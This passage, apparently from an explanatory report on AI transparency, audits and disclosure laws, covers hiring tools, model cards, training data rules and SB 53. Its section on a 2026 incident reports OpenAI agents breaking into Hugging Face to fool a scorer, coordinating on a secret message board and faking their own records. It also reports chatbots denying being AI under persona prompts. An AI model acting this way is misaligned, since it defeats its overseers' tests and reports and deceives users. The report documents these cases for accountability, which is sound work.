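| Bias test results in a sales questionnaire | Retailer | Yes, before signing | Buy another product or negotiate |
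| Model card on a website | Software firm | Only if staff look for it | Switch models, if another is suitable |
| Links to sources in a chatbot's answer | Chatbot user | Yes | Check the answer or ignore it |
| Notice that AI will screen applications | Job applicant | Sometimes, before applying | Apply elsewhere, if there is another suitable job |
| Entry in a public register of government AI | Citizen | Rarely | Complain to an official, politician or journalist |

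The sales questionnaire is the most like the restaurant grade. The retailer reads it while deciding what to buy, and a software firm that loses the sale soon finds out and can ask why. But diners avoid dirty restaurants to protect their own health, whereas wrongful rejections mainly hurt applicants, so the retailer may accept a cheap tool that turns away good people unless it fears a discrimination claim.

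The error rate matters much more to applicants, but they have far less power to act on it. Even where they can look up a bias audit, as New York City's hiring law intends, applicants who need the job can hardly look for another employer with better software. They are in much the same position as the workers who read the labels on hazardous substances.

A single letter grade for AI products would be easy to read, but Fung and colleagues note that ratings depend on broad agreement about what counts as good. Most people agree that rodent droppings in a kitchen are bad, but a hiring tool can do well on one measure of fairness and badly on another.

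### What 71 people wanted to know

In 71 interviews averaging about 45 minutes, Balayn and colleagues asked people what they need. They began with each person's daily work and worries about harm before turning to explainability and transparency.

| Role | Information they emphasised | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, AI researchers and quality assessors | Design decisions; the model's confidence in a prediction | Choosing a model to adapt, fixing faults and spotting possible harms |
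| User experience designers and researchers | Guidelines for responsible use | Passing them on to customers |
| Product managers, working with designers | Essential facts, such as how the company handles customer data | Winning customers over and satisfying ethics reviewers |
| End users | Who made the model | Judging whether the company is trustworthy |

About half of participants (53 per cent) mentioned how the model's makers had designed it, and 47 per cent wanted to know the reasoning that led to an output. Only 22 per cent mentioned the model's limits, and 18 per cent mentioned how its makers had evaluated it. Just 2 per cent, all of whom dealt with customers in their jobs, mentioned measures of fairness, the kind of result that the tester at the software firm found.

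Several people who deployed AI systems realised that they didn't know what harm the systems could do, and so couldn't ask for the relevant information. A contractual right to ask questions is of limited use to a retailer in this position, because it has to suspect that career breaks might matter before it can ask about them. A standard questionnaire can help because someone else has already thought of the questions.

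Providers had a similar problem getting information about those downstream. A quality assessment team wanted to know about customers and end users so that it could test for social biases, but said its place in the supply chain made this information impossible to get.

Making an AI system transparent does not necessarily make its outputs fair, although one participant argued that it does. If the software firm published its whole scoring rule, including the line that deducts points for a career break, the scores would stay the same until the firm changed the rule. Publication might lead to a fairer rule if a customer objected or a regulator stepped in.

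Balayn and colleagues presented these as early results in a workshop paper. They recruited participants through their professional contacts and those contacts' recommendations, so the percentages may not apply to the whole industry. The sample also included very few members of the public. Every end user wanted to know who had made the model, but only 2 per cent of participants mentioned this, which suggests that only one or two of the 71 participants were end users.

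Interviews are also an imperfect guide to what information people need. The participants make decisions about AI, yet many of the items that earlier research had identified never came up in their interviews. Balayn and colleagues concluded that lawmakers can't define disclosure duties solely by asking people what they want to know.

### A survey of users, builders and policymakers

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) covers the public much better. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who make or advise on AI policy. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, ranging from source citations to independent audits, then said whether an AI tool they had used recently or regularly offered each one.

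| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features, out of 100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share of features reported as available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The groups considered transparency about equally important, but end users found much less of it. Some of this difference is probably because builders know better where to look. For example, 80 per cent of builders said their tool provided privacy information, compared with 66 per cent of end users, although a commercial AI product without a privacy policy would be unusual.

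Many respondents didn't know whether a disclosure existed. 121 didn't know whether independent audits were available for their tool, and 112 didn't know whether training data information was. For features that appear during use, such as citations, between 10 and 35 people were unsure. Users can't consider an audit when choosing a chatbot if they don't know whether one was done.

End users reported the largest shortfall for confidence indicators, which show the system's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. These would meet Fung and colleagues' conditions unusually well, because they are short and appear next to the answer. But they would help only if answers marked "96% confident" were right about 96 per cent of the time.

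The information people wanted also depended on the task. Only 12 per cent of end users put a statement of the system's proper uses among their three most useful features when the question was where the magnetic north pole is, compared with 44 per cent when they imagined asking about a headache that had lasted for hours. Builders became more interested in information such as audits and training data when they had to choose a model for a product. A disclosure designed for one decision may therefore be of little use for another, even to the same person.

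The sample was far from representative of the world's population. Thirty-six per cent of respondents lived in the United States and 32 per cent in South Africa, and only 12 people came from the poorest group of countries. The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 110 through professional networks. People on Prolific may be more comfortable with technology than most, so the survey could understate the public's difficulties. The policymakers came mainly through the researchers' own contacts and may care more about transparency than their colleagues do.

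Smith and colleagues also calculated a "gap" for each group by subtracting availability from importance, and got 35 points for end users and 17 for builders. The direct question about needs is better evidence, because these scores are hard to interpret. If everyone rated a feature 4 out of 5, which converts to 75 out of 100, and 75 per cent of people had it, the gap would be zero even though a quarter lacked a feature they considered important.

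Smith and colleagues warn companies not to treat the results as a reason to publish less documentation. Builders and policymakers who know about model cards find them useful. A software firm needs them more than a casual chatbot user does.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

Telling people that they are talking to a machine should be the easiest AI disclosure to get right, because it is a single fact that anyone can understand and a chatbot can state it during the conversation. The EU's AI Act and a California law both require companies to disclose this in certain situations.

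In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably chatbots disclose that they are AI when someone asks. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, put 20 versions of the question to six text models. They paired each version with 35 system prompts and ran each pairing ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. Only a clear statement that the system was AI counted as disclosure.

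With an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50 per cent for most models. When the prompt included an instruction not to disclose this, every model did so less than 1.5 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to always disclose raised the rate, but it stayed below 25 per cent.

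In the hiring chain, the model company could train its model to answer honestly, and the software firm could accidentally undo this by giving its interview assistant a friendly name and a life story. An applicant who asked whether "Jane" was a person might then get a false answer that neither company intended.

The exact rates are probably out of date, because the test used older models such as GPT-4o. It also covered only single questions in English, and people in a long conversation may ask less directly or never think to ask. But the weakness the test exposed comes from how companies build on each other's models, so better models won't necessarily remove it.

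Lawmakers may focus too much on disclosing whether an output came from AI. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about a third of policymakers prioritised knowing this, compared with 13 to 15 per cent of end users and builders. End users cared more about whether the answer was true.

### Seeing a system without being able to govern it

A person can understand a disclosure and still have no influence over the system it describes. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticised the common assumption that people who can see inside a system know how it works and can govern it. They described ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. For example, people may have no power to act on what is disclosed, an organisation can bury important facts among unimportant ones, and a system can change after people have inspected it. Disclosure also tends to make individuals responsible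 for finding the information, interpreting it and acting on it.

Looking inside a model may not lead to understanding, since a fully published model can still produce scores that nobody can explain. Ananny and Crawford argued that people should look across a system, at how its technology, staff and institutions work together. In the hiring example, this would mean asking what recruiters do with the scores as well as how the model produces them.

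The Canadian government released a public register of its AI systems in November 2025. About 86 per cent of the 409 systems are for government staff, so the public mostly encounters them through officials' decisions. One entry describes a tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review its flags. A traveller who suspected a false match would learn that the tool exists, but not how much weight an officer gives to it. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability".

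The register is also incomplete, covering 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 organisations. Das and colleagues couldn't find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that helps staff process visa and permit applications, at least under that name. They studied only the register's contents, so they can't tell whether officers have good procedures that it leaves out. Such procedures might protect a traveller, but people can't learn about them from the register.

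### Experts who read for the public

Defenders of transparency can reply that members of the public don't need to read disclosures themselves. Few people read company accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and their findings reach investors. Fung and colleagues describe American environmental groups that used technical pollution data to rank factories and let residents search the rankings by postal code. An employer with staff to analyse hospital safety data can similarly rank hospitals for its workers.

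Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that holding algorithms to account requires a critical audience. That audience can be small. Das and three colleagues noticed omissions in the Canadian register that an ordinary reader would almost certainly miss. Ho likewise argues that detailed inspection data let experts examine how well food safety programmes work and explain their findings to consumers. The grades in the window alone would not have revealed that inspectors were inflating them.

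There is good reason to publish the same information at two levels of detail. Managers at a retailer that uses an AI hiring product might want a one-page summary of its error rates, while a researcher would need the results for each group of applicants, the method and the model version. AI may also make expert reading easier, since the AI agent that helped compile the Stanford transparency index found information the human researchers had missed.

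Experts have interests of their own. Fung and colleagues point out that an environmental group might exaggerate a danger to attract members. A consultant who ranks hiring tools might earn fees from the companies that sell them. Their work also needs funding, and a newspaper is more likely to investigate a famous chatbot than a small firm's hiring product.

Experts can help the public understand most of what is disclosed, but they can't give the public control over the AI systems involved. A researcher can explain to a job applicant that the retailer's tool is biased, but the applicant will still have to use it to apply. The explanation becomes useful when it reaches someone with more power, such as a large customer, a regulator or a court.

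### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can do harm even when people understand it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the behavioural researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and got advice from another student who could study it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this conflict.

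| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, kept secret | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advice had gone up by $4, so the extra discount wasn't enough. On average, estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't, and their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and they may have felt less guilty because the estimators knew about the conflict.

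These experiments didn't involve AI, but a similar problem could arise when a company earns money from its chatbot's recommendations. Smith and colleagues gave end users a story about a man who tells a shopping chatbot that he wants running shoes for under $100. It recommends a pair for $140, and he wonders whether sponsorship influenced the choice. A "sponsored" label would confirm his suspicion, but he still wouldn't know how much worse the shoes were than the best alternative. He might easily discount the advice too little, as the students did.

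A chatbot doesn't feel guilty, so the second explanation can't apply to it directly. But it could apply to the people who decide how strongly the chatbot favours sponsors, since they may feel freer to favour sponsors once a label warns the customer. That is only a guess, because a product team has managers, lawyers and a reputation to think about, and the students didn't.

The findings apply less well to disclosures of test results and known limits. The estimators learned that their adviser had a reason to exaggerate, but not by how much. If they had known that the advice was usually $6 too high, they could have subtracted $6. An error rate for applicants with career breaks is closer to that $6 figure, because the retailer can learn from it who is affected and how badly. A vague warning that "AI can make mistakes" is closer to what the estimators were told, and it might make a software firm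 feel that it has done its duty.

The advisers in the coin experiment also couldn't refuse the conflict of interest. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice, and more of them avoided the conflict when they would have to disclose it. An AI company that had to label every paid recommendation might likewise decide not to sell any.

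## How disclosed claims are checked

A disclosure can reach the right reader in plain language and still be wrong. One example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which people often cite as a success for transparency. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by 46 per cent between 1988 and 1999. But independent estimates for Houston, a centre of the petrochemical industry, put emissions there at about four times the reported levels.

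Underreporting extended beyond Houston. *Who's Counting*, a 2004 report by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, extrapolated the Texas environmental regulator's studies of underreporting to the whole country. It concluded that refineries and chemical plants were releasing four or five times as much pollution as reported, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Naked City*.

The companies may have reported low figures without lying. Most of them estimate their air pollution instead of measuring it, using formulas that assume an average amount for each type of activity. Scientific American reported that government auditors have questioned these estimates for decades. According to the Center for Public Integrity, researchers who took measurements in Houston suspected that the low figures came from calculation methods the US Environmental Protection Agency had approved. If so, checking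 only the companies' arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

If every factory consistently reported a quarter of its true emissions, the 46 per cent fall would still be accurate. But a plant that released 400 tonnes in both years could report 100 tonnes in the first and 54 in the second by changing the formula it used to estimate emissions. Scientists later flew a plane through the plumes around Houston and found that emissions had fallen but were still underestimated (AGU, *Texas Petrochemical Emissions Down, but Still Underestimated*). So at least some of the improvement was real, though the companies' own figures can't show how much, or whether disclosure caused it.

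### What an outsider has to see

To check a claim about an AI system, an outsider needs access to something the company controls, enough evidence to draw a conclusion, and a standard for judging the claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. The table applies this comparison to the hiring product and adds the company's internal records.

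| What the auditor can see | A claim this could confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "Our data includes CVs with career breaks" | How the finished model treats those CVs |
| Training procedure | "We never rewarded the model for preferring unbroken careers" | Whether it learned to prefer them anyway |
| The system's structure, without the values it learned in training | "No applicant is rejected before the scoring stage" | Which applicants get low scores |
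| Outputs for any input the auditor chooses | "A career break doesn't lower the score" | Why the score changes, and what the firm knew |
| The complete trained model | The same claim, with more chance of finding the cause of a fault | Where the data came from and why the firm made its choices |
| Internal records and staff | "We tested for bias before launch" | Whether the product behaves as the records say |

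Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access (the fourth row). Training data and procedures are only indirect evidence, because the same data can produce models that behave very differently. Testing the finished model shows what it does, reveals few trade secrets, and can happen before launch. The tests also don't need redesigning when the company changes the model's inner workings.

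Black-box tests provide little evidence of a company's reasons. Around 2017, Facebook ranked posts in its news feed by giving emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. Someone who could see only the feed would probably have struggled to identify the weighting as the cause.

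Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of black-box results by describing them as guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, and they list manipulation of audits as an unsolved problem. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. A software firm could similarly give an auditor a different version of its hiring product from the one a retailer uses. The auditor could make this harder by sending test CVs through the retailer's account without warning the firm.

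### Who has to prove what

An auditor can pass or fail a product on the same evidence, depending on what the auditor presumes. Suppose the software firm claims that its product shortlists applicants with and without career breaks at rates no more than five percentage points apart. An auditor submits 100 CVs of each kind. The product shortlists 40 of those without a break and 30 of those with one, a gap of ten points.

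If the true gap were exactly five points, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more about 23 per cent of the time. An auditor who presumes that the firm complies unless there is strong evidence otherwise would therefore have to pass the product. An auditor who presumes that it doesn't comply would fail it, because a ten-point gap doesn't show that the true gap is below five. With 1,000 CVs of each kind and the same rates, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 per cent of the time, and both auditors would reject the claim.

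Cen and Alur point out that the presumption also affects how much data a company is willing to hand over. A software firm benefits from providing as little as possible if the auditor has to prove a violation, but from providing plenty if the firm has to prove that it complies. New York City's hiring law calls for statistically significant audits without settling which presumption applies.

Running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who checks 20 groups of applicants, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one if the tests are independent. A firm could fairly object to a report that mentioned only the one bad result. The auditor can address this by announcing the number of tests in advance and setting a stricter threshold for each.

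### Why training data claims are so hard to check

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The EU also requires a summary, using a standard template. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in this kind of policy, each of which leaves a gap. Lawmakers require disclosures that don't serve the stated goal (the specification gap), assume companies will disclose accurately (the enforcement gap), and expect accurate information to change company behavior and public understanding (the impact gap).

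To show the first gap, they divide disclosure into levels.

| Level | What the developer provides | What outsiders can verify from the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the data, such as size, sources, processing and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material | Very little |
| 1b | Facts about its supply, such as licences, consent and the pay of people who label data | Almost nothing |
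| 2a | A yes or no answer on whether a particular document is in the data | Sometimes a strong hint, but no proof |
| 2b | Samples or parts of the data | Whether the developer probably used them, but not what it left out |
| 2c | All the data | The same, because the developer may have held something back |

A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book needs an answer at level 2a, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one. AB 2013 requires only level 1 disclosure, and lawmakers weakened even that after industry groups objected, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". In its statement under the law, which covers all its generative AI services, Google says that its datasets may include copyrighted material. OpenAI's statement is similarly general. Anthropic's is the most detailed, but Shen and colleagues consider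 none of the three specific enough to protect authors or people whose personal data the companies used.

The novelist could test the model herself by typing in the first half of a page and seeing whether the model completes it. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because a model can train on a book without repeating it. If it does, she still can't be sure the model trained on her book, because the passage may have come from a review that quoted it. Researchers have also shown that language models can reproduce some passages word for word without having trained on them.

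Other claims leave even less evidence. Nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the people who labelled its training data were paid what the company says, or whether people consented to the use of their messages. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend partly on complaints from workers and data owners who know that a statement is false.

It is easier to confirm that a company used the data it disclosed than to confirm that it disclosed everything. A researcher can test whether the disclosed text was used by comparing how well the model predicts it with how well the model predicts similar text from elsewhere. To check for omissions, the researcher has to guess what might be missing. A company that used pirated books could therefore publish a truthful list of every other source and pass many of the available tests.

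In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a US court let the plaintiffs inspect training data. Direct access like this helps, but an inspector still has to decide what counts as a match. For example, a search for exact phrases from a book would miss paraphrases and translations of it.

Better methods may become available. An author can plant a unique, meaningless phrase in a text before publishing it, then look for signs of that phrase in later models, but this doesn't help with books already published. A developer could also commit to a dataset before training and use cryptography to prove that it trained on nothing else, but this is still being researched for models of this size.

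Supporters of these laws often compare them to nutrition labels, which can themselves be inaccurate. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up on random checks. Laboratories can measure the vitamins in food, but no comparable test exists for most claims about training data. AB 2013 doesn't address verification or name an enforcement agency, and fear of copyright lawsuits gives developers a reason to keep their summaries vague.

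Labels can be accurate and still achieve little. After US law required food companies to disclose sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for overreporting it than for leaving it out. An AI developer can similarly write that its data "may include" almost anything. Customers also have few alternatives if every leading developer trains on as much of the internet as it can get.

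Shen and colleagues base this on law, technical research and experience with other labels, and they wrote just after AB 2013 took effect. They support better-designed disclosure. xAI has sued to block the law but makes a related criticism. It argues that the statute contains no explanation of how the information would help consumers, and that the law mainly benefits competitors.

Checking training data may be the wrong way to look for bias in a model. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, and a model trained on representative data can still be biased. The software firm would learn more from running test CVs through the model than from a perfect description of its training data.

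### A second test of facial analysis products

Researchers can run tests like these without a company's permission if the company sells access to its product. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the error rates of IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a Chinese service. All three did worst on women with darker skin.

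Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in 2018 and added two companies that the first study hadn't named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
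| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three named companies released updates within seven months of the first audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Across all the photographs, Amazon got 8.7 per cent wrong and Kairos 6.6 per cent, much higher error rates than those of the named companies.

This is some of the best evidence that publishing an outsider's results can improve an AI product, but it comes from only five companies, and nobody ran the test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Those two may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start, though this is less likely because their 2018 error rates closely resemble those of the named companies a year earlier. Besides being publicized, the named companies knew exactly which test they had failed, and they could have fixed their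 products after receiving the same results privately.

Later findings strengthen the case for naming companies. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon, which had by then been publicly audited too, had also updated its product. On a different set of photographs, Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had been publicly audited. The paper warns that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicise. Likewise, a software firm that reads a damning report about how its product treats career breaks may fix that problem but leave the product's treatment of non-native speakers unchanged.

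Accuracy may have been the wrong goal. The same paper mentions that facial analysis locked some transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts, a problem that a test with only two gender categories can't detect. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender classification in its facial analysis service.

### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased AI model, so they need the developer's cooperation to examine it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The assessment therefore rested partly on OpenAI's own statements.

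METR had much closer access to the raw evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking problems. It first reported that they had broken in to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI.

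*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found a different main motive. The agents could already generate the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a check. The correction matters because a company whose agents try to fool a scorer has to do more than secure the solutions. It also has to ask which of its other test results it can trust.

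The team could reach this conclusion because it had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited it back twice and provided a much broader set. The team then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' secret message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its records had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Nobody could have checked OpenAI's selection this way using only a published report.

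Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's 37-page report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues didn't print the full wording either, but they reported that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one intended method and warned that it would fail if it used another. So the agents hadn't simply been invited to win by any means.

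On other points, the team had to rely on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI attested that the records were unredacted and that no critical steps had occurred in the ten days before it wiped an earlier message board. The team couldn't query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and it couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI disclosed in its own report that it had been unaware of the breach for a week, but the team's remit didn't cover confirming claims in that report. It also didn't cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

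Even the raw records needed checking, because the agents had experimented with faking them. The team found successful fakes, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the records. The team also had far too much material to read in six days, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The team found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule that out. These weaknesses cast more doubt on the details of particular episodes than on the motive, which appears in many agents' reasoning.

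### Auditors who depend on the company

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

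One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong praised the researchers but argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary. A right of access would address this dependence, because METR would no longer need an invitation.

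Most commercial auditors depend on the company for money as well. Cen and Alur distinguish outsiders whom a company hires, under a contract that sets the scope of their work, from those it doesn't hire, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Many people would call both groups independent. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. These advisers may have been scrupulous, but a client that dislikes an adviser's findings can choose another next time.

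Auditors have a reason to be careful because they have reputations to protect, but this doesn't always stop them from approving fraudulent accounts. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* illustrates the risk to reputation with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came to light. Andersen approved them despite having one of the best reputations in its industry. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company.

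Better evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues found that these auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59 per cent actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

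The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does show that hired auditors can routinely give badly misleading reports, and that different incentives can improve both the reports and what the companies do.

AI laws have adopted milder remedies so far. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from examining the same large online platform for more than ten consecutive years. That limit still leaves auditors with a reason to please the same client for a long time. In 2026, Illinois required developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual outside audits, California created a registry of AI auditors and a process for setting standards, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing. The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these measures, presents them as foundations. Licensing can keep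 out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't by itself change who chooses or pays an auditor.

The Gujarat system would suit hiring software fairly well. A regulator could charge every vendor a fee, assign auditors at random and repeat some of their tests, since running another thousand CVs through a product costs little. The system would be harder to use for the most advanced models, because few organisations can investigate a thousand agents' records, and random assignment achieves little when there are only two or three auditors.

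## Disclosure laws, incident reports and penalties

The auditors in Gujarat could report that a factory was breaking the pollution limit, but only the state's regulator could punish it. AI auditors are in a similar position, because a company faces a penalty only if the law lets someone impose one. Several governments have now given authorities that power over the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California's law as the first state statute to target frontier AI safety specifically. A year of serious incidents has already tested the law.

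### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, some information goes to the public and some only to the state, mainly to its Office of Emergency Services.

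| What the developer provides | Who must provide it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Yearly review; important changes within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | All covered developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | The emergency office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
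| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | The emergency office | 15 days after discovery |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | All covered developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The framework explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does when it finds them, how it protects its models from theft and who inside the company is responsible. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this. But a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, so a court can enforce promises that might otherwise be just public relations.

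Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They have to describe in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the values it learned in training), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
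- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53. Penalties apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue has to report incidents, but the law does not fine it for failing to do so.

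The bill was tougher before it passed. A September 2025 California Assembly analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed assessments of internally used models from the public documents. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

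### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act resemble SB 53. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) explains that all three require frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state and the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

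| Law | In force in December 2026? | What the public receives | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks; reports on new models | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks; reports on new models | Incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably from January 2027 | Safety frameworks | Incident reports |
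| EU, general-purpose models | Yes, since 2 August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Summary of training data | Technical documents on request; serious incident reports for the most powerful models |
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | No, from 2 December 2027 | Entry in an EU database | Technical documents on request; serious incident reports |

The Illinois date is inferred, because laws passed there in the spring usually take effect the following January. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

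The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents according to the type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to property. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day deadline, so signatories may have to report some attacks that injure nobody.

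EU regulators see much more than the public does. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and detailed reports on their models, but they publish summaries only where this would help people assess or reduce the risks. The European rules will also cover the hiring product, which SB 53 doesn't. From December 2027, the software firm will have to report serious incidents to a national authority, and these may include a discriminatory shortlist.

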